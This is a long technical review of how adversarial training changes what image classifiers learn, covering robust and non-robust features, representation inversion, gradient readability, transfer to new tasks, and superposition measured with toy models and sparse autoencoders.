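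The design may exaggerate the difference. Each image in the standard-network set is a photograph unrelated to its label, altered by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, while the robust-network images could change without limit and came to resemble their labelled class. A method that learns without labels will mostly learn what is visible in a photograph, which doesn't match the label in the standard-network set. The low ratios show that these methods ignore faint patterns when clearer content is present, but those patterns may still carry information about the class.

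Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack on networks trained on the robust-network images. Supervised networks kept 18.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 12.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. A contrastive network trained on a similar set kept 0.2% at the same ℓ∞ budget. A robust feature from one network can lose most of its robustness when another network learns it, so robustness depends on how a network computes a feature as well as on the image.

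Non-robust features can also hurt accuracy when there is no attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard models. Dropping these features lowers average clean accuracy but helps on such images.

### Removing part of a feature

In the linear example, adversarial training removes whole coordinates. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proposed that adversarial training mostly keeps a standard network's features and removes a small, fragile part of each.

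Their theory assumes that each input combines a few patterns from a large collection:

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are d possible patterns, z gives the strength of each, and ξ is noise. Only about k entries of z are non-zero, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of them. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training of a two-layer ReLU network produces many neurons whose weights are, up to constants,

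M_j + (k/d) · Σ w*_i M_i, summed over all i ≠ j

where w*_i is the weight of pattern i in the label. The first term detects a single pattern. The second, which they call a dense mixture, contains a little of every other pattern. It builds up because its direction correlates slightly with the label at every gradient step.

Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, all label weights are 1, and each input contains 25 patterns with strengths of +0.2 or −0.2, which gives it a length of 1. The dense mixture's response to a clean input is then typically about 0.0025. An attacker can change this response by 0.05, 20 times its typical size, by spreading a perturbation of length 0.2 evenly over all 10,000 patterns. Natural inputs never contain thousands of patterns at once, so nothing in standard training removes the mixture.

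The theorems show that standard training in this setting reaches almost perfect clean accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Further training on one-step adversarial examples changes the weights very little and gives almost perfect robust accuracy against every perturbation within a certain radius. The guarantee does not extend to real networks, and FGSM training, which also uses one-step examples, has collapsed on CIFAR-10.

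Allen-Zhu and Li compared each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training in AlexNet and ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The cosine similarity was typically above 0.8, compared with less than 0.2 between trained weights and their random starting values. However, they started adversarial training from the standard network, which makes similar weights more likely. The ResNet-34 networks had over 80% clean accuracy before adversarial training and over 65% after it. In the theory, dense mixtures hardly affect clean accuracy, so a large drop would suggest that real networks also lose something useful.

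The two accounts lead to different predictions about a wing detector. If adversarial training purifies the detector, a probe should still read wing colour from the network, and its readings should change less under attack. If adversarial training drops the detector, the probe should do worse even on clean images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a third explanation for the same findings: superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) develops this explanation for small models that drop their non-robust features.

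### Robust features and named concepts

The reversal in the next-class experiment is good evidence that adversarial training changes what a network learns, as well as how stable its output is. But the definition of a robust feature depends on the label, which limits what it implies about a concept such as wing colour.

If left-facing birds are equally common in every species, whether a bird faces left is uncorrelated with its species label. It therefore isn't a useful feature, robust or non-robust, and the definitions don't determine whether it is stable.

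A robust feature can also have little to do with the object. Blue water behind a gull covers thousands of pixels, and a perturbation of 8/255 can't turn it into green leaves. If gulls usually appear over water in the training images, the background is a robust feature for the label "gull". A network that stops using faint cues from the feathers might rely more on the water.

A robust feature also doesn't have to stay constant. The definition requires only that its average correlation with the label remain positive under attack, so a probe reading based on the feature could flip while the label stays the same, as in the two-unit network.

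## What the last hidden layer of a robust model encodes

Researchers can investigate what a robust network encodes about a picture, beyond its label, by searching for different pictures with the same representation. The head and any probe receive only the representation, so each produces the same output for two such pictures, however different the pictures look.

### Inverting a representation

Engstrom and colleagues ran this search on standard and robust ResNet-50 networks. They took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, and used gradient descent to change the source until its representation was as close as possible to the target's:

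minimise ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂ over δ

This procedure, called representation inversion, doesn't use the label. The search ran for 10,000 steps with no effective limit on the size of δ.

The main experiments used Restricted ImageNet, which has nine animal classes. The robust network was trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3.0, or about 2/255 per value if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image. It correctly labelled 92.4% of clean test images and 81.9% under 20-step PGD with the same limit. The standard network correctly labelled 98.0% of clean images and 4.7% under attack.

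With the standard network, the search found images that had nearly the same representation as the target but often still looked like the source. A picture that a person would call a dog could therefore have almost the same 2,048 activations as a photograph of a fish. With the robust network, the resulting images showed the target's main visible features, though they were not exact copies, whether the search started from another photograph or from random noise.

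A nine-class head uses at most eight directions of the representation to choose between classes. Eight numbers could hardly determine an animal's pose and colouring, so the robust network's other directions must carry information about the picture too. Inversion also worked for photographs from ImageNet classes outside the nine and for structured random patterns, although the network's task did not require it to represent either.

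A gradient search might fail on a standard network even if the representation contained the same information as a robust network's. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) instead trained a second network, a decoder, to turn activations back into pictures. They used AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which comes before the last hidden layer. With decoders trained on pixel error alone, the reconstructions averaged a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.6 decibels for the standard network and 19.9 for the robust one, which had about 42% less squared error. For VGG-16, a larger network, the figures were 18.4 and 21.1. A decoder can therefore recover a good deal of the picture from standard activations, but less than from robust ones. With one of the three training losses, however, the standard AlexNet scored slightly better on a measure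 of perceptual similarity.

### How far a perturbation has to go

Engstrom and colleagues repeated the search with a limit on the ℓ2 length of δ and measured how close PGD could get to the target's representation at each limit. PGD got close with a small perturbation in the standard network, but in the robust network it got close only when the limit was much larger than the training budget of 3.0.

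This is evidence of representation robustness because a close match requires a large change in the source's representation. If the two representations start at distance d, and no allowed perturbation moves the source's representation by more than r, the remaining distance is at least d − r. A near-perfect match within a small budget therefore means that r is almost as large as d. In a standard network, a faint perturbation can move the representation about as far as the distance between the representations of two unrelated photographs. The search found no such weakness in the robust network at its training budget.

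Part of this result follows from label robustness alone. Two images with the same representation get the same label. So if the source and target have different labels and no allowed perturbation changes the source's label, no allowed perturbation can give the source the target's representation. By the margin bound, the distance between the perturbed source's representation and the target's is at least the target's margin over the source's class divided by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors.

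About 63% of random pairs of Restricted ImageNet test images come from different classes, so the argument applies to most pairs. Pairs from the same class would give a stricter test. The results for limits well above 3.0 are also more informative, because adversarial training doesn't require the label to be stable at those limits.

A failed match also doesn't show that r is small, because the search pulls the representation towards only one target, and a different perturbation might push it just as far in another direction. The experiment covers only the last hidden layer and doesn't measure any named concept.

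The last omission matters because a very small change in the representation can change a concept. Suppose unrelated photographs have representations 20 apart, while two photographs of a cardinal that differ only in wing colour have representations 1 apart. A perturbation that moved the cardinal's representation by 1 in the right direction would change the wing colour it encodes, but would bring it at most 5% closer to the representation of an unrelated target. Attacks on single hidden units test such small changes more directly.

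### Visualising single components

Inversion matches all 2,048 activations at once. Feature visualisation examines a single component i of the representation, by changing a starting image x₀ to make that component as large as possible:

maximise R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ over δ

For standard networks, this usually gave Engstrom and colleagues images that looked meaningless or hardly different from the starting image. For robust networks, it gave recognisable patterns, and a given component gave the same pattern from different starting images. The test photographs that activated a component most strongly also contained its pattern.

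One component appeared to respond to stripes and another to red limbs. The researchers altered an unrelated photograph to increase one of these components, stopping as soon as it exceeded all the others. This added stripes or red limbs and left the rest of the picture recognisable.

Earlier researchers obtained clearer pictures from standard networks by constraining the search, for example by shifting the image randomly at each step or favouring natural-looking results. Engstrom and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell which patterns come from the network and which from the constraint. They obtained clear pictures from robust networks without such constraints.

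The effect doesn't depend on multi-step PGD training. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) judged by eye that one-step ℓ2 training produced similar visualisations. Training on Restricted ImageNet took about 40 hours, compared with 128 for multi-step PGD.

A readable visualisation is some evidence of robustness. If a faint perturbation could drive the "stripes" component to a very high value, the search would tend to find it, and the image would look unchanged, as often happens with standard networks. But a probe reading can flip long before a component reaches that value. The visualisation also shows only one input that activates the component strongly, so the component may respond to other things as well.

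### Readable gradients

Tsipras and colleagues had noticed a related effect in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Displayed as an image, this gradient looks like noise for a standard network but outlines the object for a robust one. Several groups have tried to explain this, and their explanations affect how much we can learn about concepts from these gradients.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, began with a linear classifier that outputs the sign of z·x. The gradient of its score is z for every image, and the distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

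ρ(x) = |x·z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For an image of fixed length, this distance is largest when the gradient is parallel to the image. Take the two-pixel image (3, 4). If the gradient is (1, 0), the boundary is 3 away, and if the gradient is (3, 4), it is 5 away. A linear classifier of this kind can therefore be more robust at an image only if its gradient looks more like the image.

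In deep networks, robustness and the similarity between gradient and image can differ. Etmann and colleagues measured both in digit and ImageNet networks, which they had made robust by penalising large gradients instead of using PGD training. Median similarity increased with median robustness, although it levelled off for digits. Within an ImageNet network, however, the two showed no visible correlation across images, which the researchers attribute to the network's nonlinearity. The linear explanation therefore holds on average but not for individual photographs.

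Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the effect without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input and can guarantee a stable label within some ℓ2 distance. They then used PGD to change images by up to 40 in ℓ2 distance to raise the score of a chosen class. A standard network produced a noisy version of the original picture, while smoothed and adversarially trained networks both produced features of the chosen class. These images often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

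Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed an explanation that doesn't need a linear classifier. They assume that natural images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, which fills only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids. At any image, the gradient g has one part along this surface and another part, g_off, pointing away from it. Small random noise u changes the output by about g·u. The average squared change is therefore proportional to ‖g‖² for noise in all directions, and to ‖g_off‖² for noise that points only away from the surface. Dividing one by the other gives

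‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

This ratio is also the share of the squared gradient that points away from natural images. If a network is much less sensitive to off-surface noise, its gradient must therefore point mostly along the surface, towards other plausible images.

Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but distinguishing real images requires some sensitivity along the surface on which they lie. Srinivas and colleagues found that robust networks are more sensitive along this surface than away from it, and that this pattern correlates well with how closely the networks' gradients resemble those of a generative model. They also describe a regime of excessive robustness, so more robustness doesn't always make gradients more readable.

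They also argue that an ideal classifier's gradient highlights only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. In a photo of an animal, it would highlight the animal and not the background, unless the background also predicts the label, as water may for gulls.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse connection in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained classifiers directly to have readable gradients and found that the classifiers became considerably more robust.

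Readable gradients are closely tied to a stable output, so they are weak evidence about internal concepts. Even a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer, can have a readable gradient. In the two-unit network, the gradient does not show that the wing reading is fragile. Inversion and feature visualisation are more informative here because they examine the representation itself.

### Whether robustness survives a new head

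A more direct test is to keep the encoder fixed and train a new linear head for a different task. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, training the head on only clean images and then attacking the combined network. The last column of the table gives robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy. The budget is 5/255 for the ImageNet encoders and 8/255 for the others.

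| Robust encoder trained on | New head trained on | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | The same 50 classes | 65.0% | 25.2% | 39% |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 50 classes | 58.5% | 15.9% | 27% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 17.7% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.6% | 11.6% | 28% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 22.7% | 26% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 15.2% | 22% |

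With standard encoders, robust accuracy was never above 0.05%.

This result bears on concepts because a linear probe is also a linear head on frozen features. Adversarial training did not target the new classes, yet some of the new heads' predictions withstood attack. The most striking case is the encoder trained on CIFAR-10. Its original head used at most nine directions, but a new head that separated 100 classes kept 28% of its accuracy under attack. Training therefore stabilised more of the representation than the objective required.

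But the protection is incomplete. In the first two rows, which have the same kind of encoder and similar images, the share kept falls from 39% to 27% when the classes are new. The new classes also probably overlap with the old ones. Recognising a wolf, for example, requires much of the information that identifies a fox. A property unrelated to any training class might therefore be less stable.

To find which layers the robustness came from, Shafahi and colleagues reset the last few blocks of robust CIFAR networks to random weights and retrained those blocks on clean images. Robustness stayed the same when they retrained only the final blocks, but dropped suddenly when they included earlier ones. The stable label therefore depends on stable features from earlier layers and not on a special head.

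Here too, testing with a weak attack can overstate robustness. With a standard ImageNet encoder and a head of five hidden layers, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 rose to 6.6%, but an attack that avoids the saturated softmax loss reduced it to zero. With the robust encoder, accuracy held up under the same attack.

Retraining the whole network on clean images removes most of the robustness. When the robust CIFAR-100 encoder was retrained on CIFAR-10 with almost no restriction, it reached 89.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.6% under PGD. With a penalty on how far the new representation moved from the original robust one, it reached 79.4% and 17.6%. The penalized network was as robust as the frozen encoder, and its clean accuracy was seven points higher.

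### Clean accuracy on new tasks

Robust encoders' stable features were also at least as useful as standard features in a transfer test that measured only clean accuracy. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) trained new linear heads on frozen ImageNet encoders for 12 datasets and chose the best architecture and training budget for each dataset. Robust encoders had higher average accuracy than standard ones on all 12, although some of the differences were negligible.

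| New task | Standard encoder | Robust encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 50.8% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Mean of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% |

Without the two CIFAR datasets, the average gain falls from 5.2 points to 2.7. When Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network instead of only the head, starting from the robust model still worked better on most tasks, but usually by about a point or less.

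Shafahi and colleagues found the opposite for ImageNet encoders on CIFAR-10, where the standard encoder reached 90.5% and the robust one 88.3%. They used a single robust encoder with an ℓ∞ budget, while Salman and colleagues could choose among many ℓ2 budgets. But the standard encoders also differ by nine points between the two experiments, which suggests that how the head was trained matters a great deal. The 14-point gain that Salman and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 may therefore overstate the benefit of robust features.

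The best training budget, ε, indicates something about what the representation contains. It was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that those other tasks depend on finer detail. If a difference between two classes is smaller than ε, the network learns to ignore it during adversarial training. As a check, they shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, which removed the fine detail. Accuracy then varied with ε on every dataset in nearly the same way as on CIFAR.

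For birds, the encoder that transfers best has therefore had only mild adversarial training. An encoder trained with a large perturbation budget may preserve the overall colour of a wing but lose a thin bar across it. A probe for the bar would then fail even on clean images.

### Comparing whole networks

The last hidden layer depends on all the layers before it, and adversarial training changes how those layers relate. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compares layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images. CKA is 1 if the arrangements differ only by rotation and scaling, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

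In standard networks, neighbouring layers formed blocks, with high similarity between layers in the same block and low similarity to layers outside it. In robust networks these blocks nearly disappeared, and layers far apart became similar to each other. The effect grew with the training budget but changed little in wider networks. Cianfarani and colleagues interpret it as a lack of specialisation, in which later layers do less new processing. Standard and robust networks with the same architecture also represented the same clean images very differently.

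They then compared the representations of clean and attacked images. In the standard network, the similarity was high in the early layers and fell almost to zero by the last, while in the robust network it remained high throughout. This agrees with the constrained inversion result and extends it to other layers, but only for attacks on the label. CKA summarises a whole set of images, so it can stay high even when the representations of some images move a lot. The robust CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy still fell from 87.6% to 44.2% under attack, so many representations had moved far enough to change the predicted label.

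### More colours and fewer objects

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) tried to name the concepts that single neurons had learned, which cannot be done with any of the measurements above. They showed each network a collection of images and used CLIP to find the word that best matched each neuron's responses. If the match was good enough, they counted the neuron as interpretable and assigned its word to a category such as colour, texture, part, object or scene.

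Of two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the standard one had 94.3% clean accuracy, and the robust one had 83.4% clean accuracy and 50.0% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. In the last block of layers before the head, the robust network had 30 neurons for colours and the standard network had 2. The robust network had fewer neurons for objects, scenes and parts, and far fewer for the classes themselves.

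| Neurons that detect | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 2 | 30 |
| Dogs | 15 | 1 |
| Cars | 11 | 3 |
| Cats | 10 | 3 |

The two networks had similar kinds of neurons early in training and diverged after about the fifth epoch. Khan and colleagues suggest that object and part detectors often rely on fine patterns, which a small perturbation can disturb more easily than it can change a colour. They think the loss of higher-level concepts may explain part of the drop in clean accuracy. They also suggest that a representation less specialised to the training classes could explain why robust networks transfer well.

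These counts depend on the method. A neuron with no good match may still be meaningful, and a network can represent "dog" through a combination of neurons that each respond to something else. The robust network still labelled 83.4% of clean images correctly, so it must have combined its features into object classes somehow. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find such combinations, which a count of single neurons misses. Khan and colleagues report the same pattern in several trained networks, but all were small and trained on ten classes. Larger networks might keep more object neurons.

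### In what sense robust features are more human-like

Engstrom and colleagues argue that people ignore small ℓ2 perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them too should learn features closer to the ones people use. Their experiments support part of this argument. In a robust network, a large change in the representation usually comes with a visible change in the input, and a single component often responds to a pattern people can name.

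But people don't necessarily use every pattern they can recognise to identify an object. Stripes, red limbs and the colours that dominated Khan and colleagues' count are all easy to name, yet a person identifies a cardinal by its crest, beak and shape as well as its red feathers. A network that relied mostly on colour could have components that are very easy to interpret and still confuse a cardinal with other red birds.

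People can recognize an object despite many large changes, such as fog, a different viewpoint or a new background. The adversarial training objective doesn't reward this, and in heavy fog the robust CIFAR-10 networks did much worse than the standard one. Inversion experiments test whether images with similar representations look alike to a person, and tests with human observers can measure this more carefully than researchers can by relying on their own impressions. But inversion experiments don't test whether images that a person recognizes as the same thing, such as a bird in sunshine and in fog, have similar representations.

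## Superposition and circuits in robust models

Khan and colleagues looked for concepts in single neurons, but a network can also store a feature as a direction across many neurons. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. To represent more than 512 features, the network can use directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A change in one feature can then alter the reading of another, so superposition may be one reason that small perturbations have large effects. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition, which might also make concept readings steadier.

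### How tiny pushes add up

Suppose the activation vector h is a sum of feature directions v_i, each of length 1 and multiplied by the strength a_i of its feature. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, split the reading of feature j into two parts:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all i ≠ j

The first part is the feature's own strength. The sum is interference from the other features, and it is zero when their directions are perpendicular to v_j. On natural inputs the interference is usually small, because few features are active at once and their contributions partly cancel. The network can also subtract a constant from each reading and set negative results to zero, which removes small false readings.

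An attacker can make the contributions add up instead of largely cancelling. Suppose feature j represents "red wing" and has a reading of 1 for a real red wing, and the network detects a red wing when the reading exceeds 0.5. Another 800 features overlap with it, 400 by +0.05 and 400 by −0.05. An unaltered photograph of a brown bird activates 20 of these at strength 1. Their combined interference is typically about 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22 in size, which is below the threshold, so the network correctly detects no red wing.

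Now the attacker adds 0.05, a twentieth of normal strength, to each of the 400 features that overlap positively with "red wing". Each overlap is 0.05, so the "red wing" reading rises by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.0, as much as a real red wing would add. If all the directions were at right angles, the attacker could add only 0.05 under the same per-feature limit, by raising the "red wing" feature itself.

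Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum argument also applies with features in place of pixels, because small changes to many overlapping features can add up in the reading of one feature. The effect grows with the number of features per dimension. If M feature directions are spread evenly over D dimensions, and the attacker can change the feature strengths by a total ℓ2 length of ε, a feature's reading can move by up to ε√(M/D). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is about 2.2ε, compared with ε when no features overlap. In a real network, the attacker controls the pixels and can produce only the combinations of features that the earlier layers allow.

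### Toy models with known features

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so researchers first tested this idea in toy models where they could choose the features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They also briefly tried using adversarial training to reduce superposition, but hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

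Gorton and Lewis went further in 2025, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network takes in 100 feature values, squeezes them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and its length is about 1 if the network stores that feature and near 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared entries of W is therefore roughly the number of stored features. Dividing that sum by the 20 hidden dimensions gives the features per dimension, so a network that stores 60 features has 3 per dimension. The paper prints the divisor as n, its symbol for the 100 input features, but dividing by 100 would give at most about 1 and could never show superposition.

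The researchers controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, so the network can store more of them. Across 30 standard models, vulnerability to the attack that Elhage and colleagues had designed rose with features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99. A gradient attack limited to 10% of the input's length gave the same trend, except for a dip where the network had arranged its features in opposite pairs. Activating one feature in a pair makes the other's reading negative, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

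Gorton and Lewis then trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than standard models. The researchers compared one standard and one robust model in detail and found that the mean interference between features was about twice as high in the standard model. An attack activated many interfering features at once in the standard model but hardly changed the robust model's pattern of activity.

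In these toy models, more superposition seems to make a network easier to attack, and training against attacks seems to reduce superposition. But the robust models resisted attack better than their level of superposition (the number of features per dimension) would explain. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of the same number of features are harder to attack than others.

The toy network's loss is its error in reconstructing all 100 features, so adversarial training penalises the network whenever an attack disturbs its reading of any feature. This loss resembles a concept-level loss, whereas an ordinary image classifier's loss depends only on the label.

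### Which features the toy models drop

A network can reduce interference by rearranging its features or by storing fewer of them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) uses the same kind of toy model to test which happens. At each of four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, the adversarially trained model dropped more features than the standard one. The features it kept tended to point in opposite directions, the arrangement in which the ReLU removes most of the interference.

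Elimadi then built a dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, to imitate the robust and non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. The values of the strong features were multiplied by 6 and those of the weak ones by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level. The standard model dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels, so it had room for all 100.

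The experiment's design nearly guarantees the perfect match. At a sparsity of 0.9, a typical input has about three active strong features, which give it a length of nearly 10. The attacker's budget is a tenth of that, or about 1, and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and leaving that feature out adds very little to the network's reconstruction error. Real features probably don't fall into two groups whose strengths differ by a factor of 30. The toy data also have no labels, so "non-robust" here means only "weak", whereas Ilyas and colleagues defined it by how well a feature predicts the label under attack.

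Still, the experiment shows how adversarial training can reduce superposition without making fragile features more stable. The weak features disappear from the hidden layer. A feature for a thin wing bar might be lost in the same way.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

If attacks work through interference, the overlaps between directions should predict what a successful perturbation looks like. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a small linear classifier. Its inputs are pieces of evidence for different classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The classifier passes this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, so the class directions must overlap.

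For a linear encoder W_e and class weight vectors w, the ℓ2 perturbation that most helps class t overtake class s is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The difference w_t − w_s also appears in the margin bound. In these models, the directions through which evidence enters the hidden layer roughly match the weight vectors that read it out. The attack therefore changes the evidence for each class, including classes unrelated to the mistake, in proportion to that class's overlap with w_t − w_s.

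In one of their examples, three classes, here called cardinal, tanager and gull, share two dimensions. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). To turn a cardinal into a tanager, the attacker moves the hidden vector along (−1, 1). The overlaps with this direction are −1 for cardinal, +1 for tanager and −1.41 for gull, so the best attack removes more gull evidence than cardinal evidence. If gull had direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, its overlap would be zero and the attack would not change its inputs.

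PGD found almost exactly these perturbations without access to the formula. The cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations and the formula's was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. With a five-dimensional layer, robust accuracy fell from 92.0% for 5 classes to 33.5% for 20. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempts changed its prediction without also changing which class really had the most evidence.

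The overlaps also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the training data did not determine the arrangement of class directions, networks with different random starts learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

Image classifiers show part of the same pattern. The researchers trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the head. For each attack, they compared how much the scores of uninvolved classes changed with the change predicted from the overlaps. With a two-dimensional layer, the correlation was 0.89. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". With ten dimensions, enough for all ten classes, the correlation was 0.16.

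But the wider layer did little to protect the classifier. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take the nearly flat robust accuracy as a sign that the vulnerability isn't just due to a lack of capacity. The wider layer removed most of the overlap between class directions, yet the network was almost as easy to attack. The cause could be superposition in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't measure, or something else. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. None of these classifiers had adversarial training, so the experiments explain how attacks work but don't show what the training changes.

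### Two measures that disagree

In a real network, researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Gorton and Lewis estimated it from how accurately an SAE reconstructs a layer's activations. They reason that a network with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn and more of them active at once, so the SAE should make larger errors. They trained SAEs that could use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time on ResNet-18 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For each limit on the number of features, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately.

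In the same study, the average number of SAE features active in the last stage of the network rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM. This fits the idea that a strong attack works by activating many features slightly. The increase may also occur because attacked images produce unusual activations, and an SAE needs more features to reconstruct these than familiar ones.

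Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how evenly a network uses its SAE features. They add up each feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives the feature a share p_i. The entropy of these shares is H = −Σ p_i log p_i, and their measure is

ψ = e^H / N

where N is the number of neurons in the layer. The quantity e^H is an effective number of features. Four features with equal shares count as exactly 4, while four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. On 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the superposition that the researchers computed from the weights.

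They then applied PGD training to networks of different sizes on tasks of different difficulty. The effective number of features rose in some cases and fell in others, so adversarial training does not always reduce superposition.

| Setting | Effect of adversarial training on the effective number of features |
|---|---|
| Digits or clothing, 2 classes | Rises, up to twice the starting number |
| Digits or clothing, 10 classes | Falls, by up to 60%, mostly in early layers |
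| One-layer networks with 8 units or filters | Falls, however many classes there are |
| One-layer networks with 512 units or 64 filters | Rises, even with 10 classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Falls, by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Rises, up to four times the starting number |

Bereska and colleagues explain this by the balance between the task and the network's capacity. In what they call the abundance regime, a network has spare capacity and adds features that help it resist attack. In the scarcity regime, a network is already short of capacity and has to give up features. The ResNet-18 results fit this explanation, since the increase in the late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Other results fit less well. With three classes, the number of features rose under weak adversarial training but fell below its starting point under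 strong training. The statistical evidence was also weaker for fully connected networks (p ≈ 0.09) than for convolutional ones (p < 0.02).

The two studies seem to contradict each other on ResNet-18, but at least two explanations could reconcile them. One is that the tasks differ. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has 10, so the same architecture could be short of capacity on ImageNet and have plenty on CIFAR-10. Under Bereska and colleagues' account, adversarial training would then reduce superposition in the networks that Gorton and Lewis studied.

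The measures themselves could also produce the conflict. In one hypothetical network, each image activates 8 features, drawn evenly from 4,000. An SAE limited to 8 features at a time can reconstruct this perfectly, and the effective number of features is 4,000. In another network, every image activates the same 50 features in varying strengths. The same SAE reconstructs this poorly, yet the effective number of features is at most 50. If adversarial training turned the second network into the first, superposition would fall by Gorton and Lewis's measure but rise sharply by Bereska and colleagues' measure.

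Neither measure captures how much the feature directions overlap, and interference depends on that overlap. Both also depend on the SAE having found the network's real features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Shi, Li and colleagues consider the link between shared directions and vulnerability established in controlled examples, but they think it remains unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks and whether vulnerability requires it. Their caution seems right, and it applies equally to the claim that adversarial training reduces superposition.

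### Circuits and faithfulness

Fewer features might still interact in complicated ways, so another approach is to measure how much of a network a behaviour needs. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) does this for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Starting from the same published weights, Elimadi trained one standard and six robust versions on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The robust versions also trained on perturbed inputs. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the attack used ten-step PGD to perturb the vectors that represent the tokens at the network's input.

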